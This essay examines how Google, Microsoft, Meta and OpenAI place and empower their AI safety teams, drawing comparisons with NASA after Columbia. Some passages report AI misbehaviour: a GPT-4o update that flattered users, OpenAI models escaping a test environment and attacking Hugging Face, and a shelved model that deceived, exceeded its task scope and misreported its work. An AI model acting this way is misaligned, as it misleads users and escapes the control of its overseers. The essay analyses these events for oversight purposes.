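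In late August 2026, a few weeks after Kavukcuoglu took charge of DeepMind, news came out that its AI responsibility team was moving to global affairs. The team tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarizes an internal email and message board discussions that The Wall Street Journal saw. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September and describes it as part of a wider reorganization.

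Team members feared that their research would become less independent. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right questions and detect threats. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing them "closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products. In 2024 it had moved responsibility staff into DeepMind to bring them closer to the models. Earlier in 2026, according to AI Magazine (2026), it had described its responsibility work as "fully embedded" in research and product development. Google may have found that scattered teams duplicated each other's work, a common reason to centralize, but it has not explained why being near the model builders had become less important.

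The move had mixed effects on the independence of Google's testers. They no longer answer to the executive responsible for Gemini's deadlines, so in that respect they are freer to report faults. But they now work for the department that argues Google's case to governments, and that department may not want those faults in a written report.

Losing access is probably the more serious problem. Responsible Innovation worked from global affairs for years, but its reviewers could judge many projects from a description. Testers who check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon need the model itself, early enough for engineers to change it. Inside DeepMind, they could at least ask developers in their own organization what was coming next.

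The testers can still influence releases if the Launch Review forum waits for their results. Little has become public since September about whether the forum does wait, or whether the testers get new versions of Gemini as early as before.

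## Microsoft and Meta: central rules, embedded advisers and product targets

Microsoft ran its AI rules from one central office, while Google moved its responsibility teams back and forth between research and policy. For several years Microsoft also had a separate team that advised product designers, but it closed that team in March 2023 and kept the central office. Meta broke up two similar teams. Both companies said that much of the work would continue inside the groups that build products, so its influence depends largely on the targets those groups have to meet.

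### Who does what at Microsoft

In 2016 Microsoft set up a committee called Aether to advise its senior leaders on AI. Its working groups study new problems, build tools and write guidance. Aether also had a group that reviewed sensitive uses of AI. Eric Horvitz's *Aether Committee Microsoft* reports that these reviews led the company to turn down some customers' projects and put limits on others.

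In 2019, Microsoft moved several of Aether's jobs to a new Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft describes Aether as an adviser and the Office as the body that runs the company's program. The Office writes rules, reviews sensitive cases and helps shape new laws. Natasha Crampton, its head, said that she reported to Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, while Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, oversaw Microsoft Research. Smith and Scott lead a Responsible AI Council, which meets every quarter.

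Microsoft Research mostly influences this work through ordinary technology transfer, by supplying methods to engineers. One of its groups studied whether common safety tests measure what they are meant to measure, and found that several could give misleading results. In 2026 Microsoft released ASSERT, a free tool that builds on that research and turns a written description of how an AI system should behave into tests.

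The fourth group, Ethics and Society, worked inside the company's AI organization. Its engineers, designers and philosophers helped product teams apply the Office's principles. One former employee said that people would read the principles and not know what to do, and "our job was to show them." The team also invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might hurt someone.

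### The end of Ethics and Society

The team had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 left it with about seven, and on March 6, 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call that their jobs were being cut too. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes these events based on interviews with current and former employees and a recording of the October meeting.

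At that meeting, John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, said that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were putting "very very high" pressure on his organization to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider. He refused, but said the team was "evolving" and that more of its work would move into the product teams. Most of the team's members got other jobs at Microsoft.

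Scott was therefore pressing for speed while helping to lead the council that oversees responsible AI. That isn't necessarily hypocritical, since someone has to weigh the two aims against each other. Microsoft closed Ethics and Society, which was in the part of the company under pressure to release products, but kept Crampton's office, which was outside it.

Microsoft told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. If managers expected a new version of its search engine, Bing, to win one point, a month's delay would cost about $170 million in revenue. They would probably have no such estimate for the harm that an ethics team hoped to prevent.

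The team's best-documented warning concerned Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In a 2022 memo, its researchers reported that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. They suggested blocking the names of living artists or setting up a marketplace to sell the artists' work to people who searched for them. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft chose a milder remedy.

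Microsoft also defended its overall record, saying it had been adding people to responsible AI work for six years, both in the product teams and in Crampton's office. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023), Crampton put the total that May at nearly 350, of whom 129 did the work full time. Closing a team of seven therefore hardly changed the headcount, but Microsoft lost a group that worked together on product design and whose manager could not move them off that work to finish a product.

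### What Microsoft's reviews change

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint safety board in 2021 to review powerful models before release. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes the investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Semafor separately criticized Microsoft for not disclosing at first that it had tested its chatbot in India.

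Microsoft's own account of the board lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed. The two accounts are compatible if the board reviewed the model at some other point, such as before its wider release. But a review held only then would not have protected the people in the earlier test.

Microsoft reviewed every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, its own family of small models, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 48 a week. To handle so many, the company asks employees a few factual questions about each product and automatically routes it to a set of requirements.

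Projects get a closer look, called a Sensitive Uses review, if they could seriously affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure them, or restrict their human rights. There were more than 450 of these reviews that year, about a quarter of all submissions since 2019. These totals measure the reviewers' workload but don't show how often they delayed or refused a project.

Influence is easier to see in individual cases. Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, went through a Sensitive Uses review. The product team and Crampton's office worried that users would leave out important details, such as a recent long flight when asking about calf pain. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and in May 2026 released it only to selected American adults. The team required Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and change calendars, to get the user's approval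 before sending or altering anything, unless the user has already given permission.

Testing also changed an image generator, MAI-Image-1. Its developers found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" might produce pictures of children, even though the request didn't mention them. They made the filter stricter, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures.

These are real changes to design, but the examples come from Microsoft's own report, and the company had every reason to choose cases that went well. The changes also required relatively little sacrifice, since none of them made Microsoft give up a product, as refusing a customer would. Microsoft has promised more for its most powerful models, committing in its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce.

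### FAIR and Meta's product groups

Facebook, as Meta was then called, founded its AI research laboratory, FAIR, in December 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of neural networks, to run it. FAIR published most of its research and had no product of its own. A separate group, Applied Machine Learning, put AI into Facebook's products. FAIR's researchers created PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks that much of the industry now uses.

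From 2018 on, the company repeatedly changed who FAIR answered to and what other AI groups it had to work with.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | LeCun became chief AI scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti took charge of both FAIR and Applied Machine Learning |
| June 2022 | FAIR joined Reality Labs, which makes headsets, and other AI teams went to product groups |
| February 2023 | Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg created a product group for generative AI |
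| January 2024 | FAIR moved to the same part of the company as that group |
| June 2025 | Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs, which included FAIR, under Alexandr Wang |
| October 2025 | Meta cut about 600 jobs at the new organization, some of them at FAIR |
| March 2026 | Meta added an applied AI engineering group under its chief technology officer |

FAIR had its largest influence on Meta's AI strategy in February 2023, when its researchers released a language model called Llama. Three days later, Zuckerberg announced the generative AI group, which took over the later versions. By spring 2025, only three of the 14 researchers who wrote the first Llama paper still worked at Meta, and some of the others had founded a competitor, Mistral.

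The fourth version of Llama disappointed many developers in April 2025. Zuckerberg responded by paying $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hiring Wang, its chief executive, to lead Meta's AI work. He did not hand Llama back to FAIR. Wang's organization assigned its most important models to a new group called TBD Lab, which the October job cuts did not affect.

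When Google faced a similar problem in 2023, it put its existing laboratory in charge of the product, but Meta built a new laboratory next to the old one. LeCun's views may help explain the difference. He had argued for years that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, so a company that wanted the best language model had some reason to give the work to someone else. Joelle Pineau, who had led FAIR, left in May 2025, and in November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company based on a different approach.

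### A change to Facebook's feed

Facebook's integrity teams tried to limit false and harmful posts, and their hardest arguments were about ranking, the order in which people see posts. In 2018 the company started to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30. A post with 20 likes, 20 angry faces and ten substantial comments would therefore score 420, more than twice the score of a post with 200 likes, despite drawing a quarter as many responses. Company researchers warned that publishers and political parties were adapting by posting angrier material.

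The ranking system also boosted posts that were predicted to spread through long chains of shares. Integrity staff found that removing this boost from posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false material, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook remove the boost more widely.

Her account of the meeting was among the documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. The Wall Street Journal published parts of it that September. Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The integrity team could design the change, test it and show that it worked, but the change still needed approval from Zuckerberg, who judged it partly by MSI, the score it was likely to lower.

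Suppose a change would reduce the spread of false posts by 20 percent and MSI by 1 percent. Under Zuckerberg's condition, the team would have to argue that the 1 percent loss was not "material". It could not win approval by showing that the reduction in false posts mattered more. A target can thus work like a veto for the people responsible for it, even if they are absent when the change is discussed.

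Facebook replied to the Journal that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. Zuckerberg also pointed out that the company had made the 2018 change even though it reduced the time people spent on Facebook. That is a fair answer to the charge that Facebook cared only about keeping people online, but it doesn't explain why MSI should outweigh a reduction in false posts. In August 2021, more than a year after Stepanov's meeting, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to share or comment on political posts.

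### Two teams broken up

Haugen had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, which dealt with elections and political misinformation. The company dissolved the team in December 2020, a month after the American presidential election, and moved its members to other teams. Haugen saw this as a sign that Facebook would no longer invest in the work. Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for integrity, said the company had merged the team into a larger one to apply the election work more broadly.

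Meta's Responsible AI team had a narrower job. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that the company had steered the team toward bias in its AI systems and away from the misinformation they might spread. Bias was a real problem, but working on it was less likely to reduce user engagement. In the June 2022 reorganization, Meta moved the team to a group concerned with social impact.

In November 2023 Meta broke up the Responsible AI team too. Most of its members moved to the generative AI product group, and others joined the AI infrastructure group. Meta said it would keep investing in safe AI and that the staff would still support responsible development across the company.

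As at Google, advisers who move closer to a product can hear about new features sooner, but they have to judge work that their own managers want to finish. When the product falls behind, those managers may also ask them to help build it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this happened to Meta's staff, because people spread over several teams no longer have a shared record of their advice.

### How typical these companies are

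Interview studies suggest that the pressures at Microsoft and Meta are common. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations, mostly in late 2019. More than half worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 volunteered for it on top of their official jobs. Some volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. Companies usually acted because of bad publicity, so one tactic was to ask in meetings what would happen if the news organization ProPublica found out.

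Most of the interviewees said they lacked a good way to measure their work. Those in product teams had to measure it in clicks, new users or customers lost, which often did not suit the work. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found the same difficulty in 25 interviews, most of them with ethics staff at technology companies. An intern at a company that depended on engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, but he never saw evidence that strong. The product team did not have to prove that the feature was safe.

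Without formal authority, ethics staff relied on persuasion. One of them, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, would find out who had the most influence on a product team before presenting his results. Kate, another interviewee, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help people "make a better product." Such persuasion can work well, especially early in a project, but it works less well when the best advice is not to build the product.

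Persuasion also depends on knowing people, and frequent reorganizations break up those relationships. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects earlier staff had tried. Reorganizations may therefore weaken an ethics team even when nobody loses a job. The seven people left at Ethics and Society said their small numbers made it hard to carry out their plans.

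Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product managers held the power because they controlled time and money. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs. The managers, however, saw themselves as upholding standards that their leaders had set. Some assumed that another team had already checked for ethical problems. One said that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff". If the ethics staff are waiting for the product manager to decide, and the product manager assumes that the ethics staff already have, a problem can reach customers without anyone having approved it.

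In the survey, 77 percent of respondents said it was unclear what responsible use of AI meant. About 80 percent had taken at least one precaution, most often protecting private data. Only 14 percent had tried to make a system misbehave, which takes more time and skill. All the precautions were more common where leaders were committed to responsible AI. Clear incentives were linked to precautions that take more resources, such as audits and bias testing, but not to protecting data.

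Smith and colleagues report that a company policy on generative AI made this adversarial testing up to 14 times more likely. The figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference. If 5 percent of people without a policy test their systems, the odds of testing are 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 14.4 raises the share to about 43 percent, less than nine times as many. That would still be a large effect, but companies that write policies may also employ people who would have done the testing anyway. Many respondents were also using AI tools at work, not building them.

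Most of these studies are weakened by their reliance on people who agree to talk, who may be unusually frustrated or committed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements. A finding is more convincing when it recurs across many samples, and in the review by Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development.

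The same review found progress. Studies from before 2023 mostly described individuals improvising, while later ones more often describe specialist jobs, regular fairness tests and standard documents. Some employees now have documentation among their performance targets. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies because they were struggling to stay in business and seldom had a team for the work. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so at least some corporate researchers can publish unflattering conclusions about their industry.

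One proposed remedy is the authority to stop a project. Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop for people from industry, universities, government and civil society, where 13 groups of four to six discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups recommended a veto that nobody could overrule for other reasons, available to everyone from individual employees to oversight committees and outside board members. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their support for a veto is unsurprising. They did not have to decide what the company should do if an employee wrongly vetoed a project.

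## OpenAI: safety teams with promised resources, new managers and a delayed model

OpenAI sells the models that its own researchers build, so its safety teams don't have to win over a separate product division. But they compete with those researchers for computer chips, and they need someone with authority to act on their findings. In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised chips for safety research. Since then it has repeatedly changed who its safety staff report to.

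### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Its job was to find ways of controlling superintelligence, a hypothetical AI much smarter than people. The plan depended on vast amounts of computing power, because the team intended to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and have it do most of the work.

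In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence. The promise was generous but loosely worded. It covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as the company bought more. The compute was promised for work on the problem rather than to the Superalignment team, and OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute. The promise also had no schedule. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that nobody had explained whether it meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth.

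Suppose a company has secured a billion chip-hours for the next four years and promises a fifth of them, 200 million, to a safety research team. It could keep that promise by providing 50 million a year, or by providing 10 million a year for three years and 170 million in the fourth. If it closes the team after ten months, the team will have had about 42 million chip-hours on the first schedule and about 8 million on the second. And if the company buys more chips and uses a billion chip-hours in the fourth year alone, 50 million will be only 5 percent of its computing power that year.

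Half a dozen people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 percent under any interpretation of the promise. It received a share of the regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" computing between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

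Kahn's sources were anonymous, and he does not report how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests. Chips were scarce, and perhaps every team got fewer than it wanted, but a promised share is supposed to protect a team from that kind of shortage.

At General Electric, the laboratory's director controlled the money from the levy once it came in. OpenAI had publicly promised Sutskever and Leike a percentage of its computing power, but they still had to ask for chips every quarter. The executives who answered their requests were also responsible for building and releasing new models, which needed the same chips.

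Access to chips seems to have depended heavily on Sutskever. In November 2023, as a board member, he voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems getting computing power got worse after this, while one said they had existed from the start, and they could both be right. The sources also thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing to argue for its share. Similarly, Mervin Kelly had twice got money for Bell Labs by offering to resign, which works only for someone the company badly wants to keep.

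The team did publish some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. One source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and argued for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. The disagreement was about method as well as computing power, since Altman and Brockman put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones.

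At the time, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticized the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing it. Even so, some complaints from those years are probably missing from the public record.

### New managers

OpenAI has since closed or rearranged several other groups. Most of the changes below appear in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

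| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI closed Superalignment and moved its researchers into the wider research organization |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigned as head of the AGI Readiness team, and OpenAI closed it |
| February 2026 | OpenAI closed the Mission Alignment team after 16 months and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety |
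| Late July 2026 | OpenAI divided the work of its Preparedness team by subject, though it denies disbanding the team |

Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, left at the time of the July merger. His work had included model alignment and testing for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis and was soon speaking for the company as its head of safety.

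The Preparedness team tested whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated this account and a day later added OpenAI's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

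The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and different people now lead the work on different risks. The accounts differ on whether specialists with a common boss are still a team. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still listed both a head of preparedness and a head of safety systems. The spokesperson's reply in August mentioned only Jain.

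Dividing the work by subject helps because a biologist is better placed than a hacker to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus. But some dangers cut across subjects. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, warns about models that are good at hacking and can also work alone for long periods. Such a model might get around the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk too. This possibility was no longer remote by the time of the reorganization, because earlier in July OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jain now seems to be the person who has to consider what an escape like that means for the biology tests.

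### Inside research or outside it

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that he wanted the July merger to give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Two years earlier, after OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its research organization, several outside AI safety experts had made a similar case to The Information. They said separating the researchers might have been a mistake, partly because it encouraged an "us-versus-them" attitude.

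Chen's argument is strong for faults that arise during training, when engineers can still change how they reward the model fairly easily. Once the model is finished and has a release date, the main choices left are to patch it, delay it or accept the fault. A safety researcher who first sees the model at that stage can report faults but is too late to influence its training.

Critics of the merger reply that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less leverage to delay or block a product. Glaese is now responsible both for research progress and for deciding whether that progress is safe. She may weigh these responsibilities fairly, but when they conflict, the safety staff no longer have a separate boss to take their side.

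Which arrangement is better depends on what happens to warnings that managers don't want to hear. Suppose a model has ten serious faults. An embedded team finds eight early, and its managers fix the six that are easy to fix. A separate team finds only five, because it sees the model late, but it can hold up the release until engineers fix them all. The embedded team gets more faults fixed. But if the two its managers left alone were the most dangerous, and the separate team found both, the company would have been safer with the separate team.

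### Who can stop a release

The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI revised in April 2025, gives the final decision on a release to the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company studies the test results and recommends what to do, but it cannot veto a launch. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can accept a risk that the group considers too high. The leadership can also decide without the group, which in the framework's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

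The same leaders decide how much to spend on safeguards, so safety staff still depend on them for resources, as Superalignment did. But the framework makes it harder to ignore a warning quietly, because OpenAI has to record the group's decisions and reasoning. Any employee can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information.

The board sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision or order a different course. It acts partly through its Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, the committee only advised the board, and its four members included Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to examine. That September, OpenAI turned it into a board oversight committee with authority to delay launches over safety concerns, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety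 board*. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the same power. By May 2026, the committee belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the company's structure.

On paper, the board can veto a launch, a power the safety teams lack. The veto's effectiveness depends on whether the directors are willing to use it and on what they know. Tech Brew, summarizing the New Yorker's investigation in April 2026, reports that Altman's allies had filled the board. The investigation also found that board members had considered the internal safety reviews of GPT-4 incomplete. The committee can demand reports from the company's leaders, but it has to know which reports to ask for.

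Altman's views matter a great deal under these rules. In an interview for the same investigation, quoted by Tech Brew, he said that much of traditional AI safety did not suit his "vibes", but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects." His remarks suggest that a safety team may have to persuade somebody who does not share its assumptions, though they do not mean he would release a model he believed was dangerous.

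### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained what had happened in a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The engineers had added a new reward to the model's training, based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The usual pre-launch tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, and the company had no test that measured flattery.

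OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions. It went with the numbers and later called this the wrong decision. The numbers could hardly have shown the problem, because people who have just been complimented are quite likely to click thumbs-up. Facebook's integrity staff had faced a similar difficulty when they proposed changes that would lower the score by which Mark Zuckerberg judged them.

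The formal safety process probably did not apply to the update. The Preparedness Framework deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it covers small updates only if they make a model unexpectedly more capable. Ten days before the release, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. So the testers could voice their doubts, but no rule required anyone to delay the launch until someone had investigated them.

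Chen could fairly cite this case, since a safety researcher who was present when the engineers chose the thumbs-up reward might have objected weeks before the launch. But the testers noticed the problem in time and lacked only the power to delay the release, so his critics could cite it too.

Afterward OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgment and users' reactions looked good. This changed the standard for a release but left reporting lines the same.

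### From a slowdown to a shelved model

The Preparedness Framework has a stricter rule for a model whose abilities reach its "Critical" level. OpenAI is supposed to halt the model's development until the company has specified good enough safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

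After the attack on Hugging Face, outside experts told Nolan (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that OpenAI's models might already have crossed this line. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing, had critical abilities. It slowed Astra's development, expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused AI training for two weeks (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). It had also stopped its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and gave no date for resuming it.

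On September 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. The company said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to put safeguards in place.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule, because it slowed development rather than halting it. The rule allows development to continue once the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI was writing new ones that August. In effect, the company could end the halt by deciding that its new standards were good enough. Glaese, one of the executives who presented the standards to reporters, said they would "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. She was helping to explain limits on research while holding a senior research job, a combination that Chen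 had wanted and his critics had feared.

OpenAI had planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it had done worse than the previous model in two evaluations, of staying within the authorized scope of a task and of reporting what it had done.

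Jain publicly explained the decision, but she may not have made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he had chosen would have made it, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, unless the board stepped in. Tests by Jain's staff clearly influenced the decision, but the staff might not have been able to stop the release if Altman had wanted it.

### What the two decisions say about embedding

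OpenAI released a model in April 2025, before the merger, despite its testers' doubts, but held one back because of its tests in September 2026, less than three months after the merger. This is the opposite of what critics would have expected if moving safety into research removed the power to delay a release. But two decisions are not much evidence, and several other things had changed between them.

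In 2025 the testers had a feeling that something was wrong, but in 2026 Jain could point to two evaluations in which the new model had done worse than the old one, which is much harder for an executive to dismiss. In the meantime, OpenAI had also promised to let deception block a launch. That promise may explain the second decision better than the new reporting line does.

OpenAI was also under more outside pressure. Forty-two state attorneys general were investigating it, and it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A planned share sale gives a company reason to release products quickly, but also to avoid scandal. After the attack on Hugging Face, a model that exceeded its instructions and did not report what it had done would have worried almost any executive, regardless of where the safety team was placed in the company.

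Holding back GPT-6.1 also did relatively little harm to OpenAI's business. The company still had the previous model to sell, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It would be harder to hold back a model that puts OpenAI well ahead of its competitors, or one it needs to catch up with them.

The two structures also differ less than they seem to. According to The Next Web, the July merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader, so Heidecke's teams may not have been fully separate in 2025. The people who tested GPT-6.1 had also developed most of their skills and methods before Glaese took charge. If embedding weakens a safety team, it will probably do so slowly, as managers set new goals and decide whom to promote.

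The shelving of GPT-6.1 did not reassure at least one senior employee. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", as Digital Market Reports recounts in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. The September decision supports the claim about slowing down, but it does not settle Robinson's complaint, because a company can make a good decision about one model while its staff still find it hard to raise problems with others. Robinson had seen far more of the process than outsiders can, although people who resign in protest tend to be less satisfied than their colleagues. In November, OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company, and they may eventually be able to judge whether Robinson or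 OpenAI was right.

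## Independent control functions: evidence from NASA, banks and outside evaluators

A product division may be glad to pay for a useful invention, but it has little reason to pay for work that could delay its product. In the pump example, the head of pumps might buy a better sensor from the laboratory, but she probably won't pay for a test that could hold up her launch. The laboratory can offer the sensor to the bed division if she turns it down, but nobody else in the company will want to buy the test.

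Suppose the laboratory's sensor has a fault that has a 1 in 20 chance of causing injuries that would cost the company $100 million. Fixing it would delay the launch by three months and cost the pump division $3 million in profit. The company should fix it, because the expected loss from leaving it is $5 million. But if the head of pumps launches on time, there is a 19 in 20 chance that nothing will go wrong. If she delays, she will certainly miss this year's target, and she may never learn whether the delay prevented anything. The $100 million also doesn't include everything the patients could lose.

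Research laboratories are an incomplete model for safety teams. Letting divisions choose and pay for research can make a laboratory more useful, but the same rule would let a division avoid an unwelcome safety test. Safety staff at NASA and risk officers at banks are closer comparisons because their job is to restrain other people. However, they may object too often, because people blame them for accidents but seldom for lost sales.

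### NASA's safety staff before and after Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see such strikes mainly as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that the shuttle program's safety staff had often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to analyze them. NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem," but the board concluded that the program did not work that way.

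The board blamed this partly on how NASA organized and funded the work. The safety staff depended on the shuttle program for resources and could do little detailed analysis of their own. In meetings, they had to accept the engineers' conclusions or argue with people who knew more than they did. Pressure over costs and deadlines could influence them without anyone intending it.

NASA had received similar advice before. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office at its headquarters but left the shuttle program in control of much of its own safety work.

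In 2003 the board wanted NASA to set up an independent engineering authority and an independent safety program. The Christian Science Monitor's *A harsh critique of NASA's culture* reports that headquarters would fund both directly, rather than through the shuttle budget. The two would check that a shuttle was ready to launch, have sole power to waive technical requirements, and decide which faults counted as anomalies needing attention. That last power might have mattered most for Columbia, because the shuttle program had gradually stopped treating foam strikes as serious.

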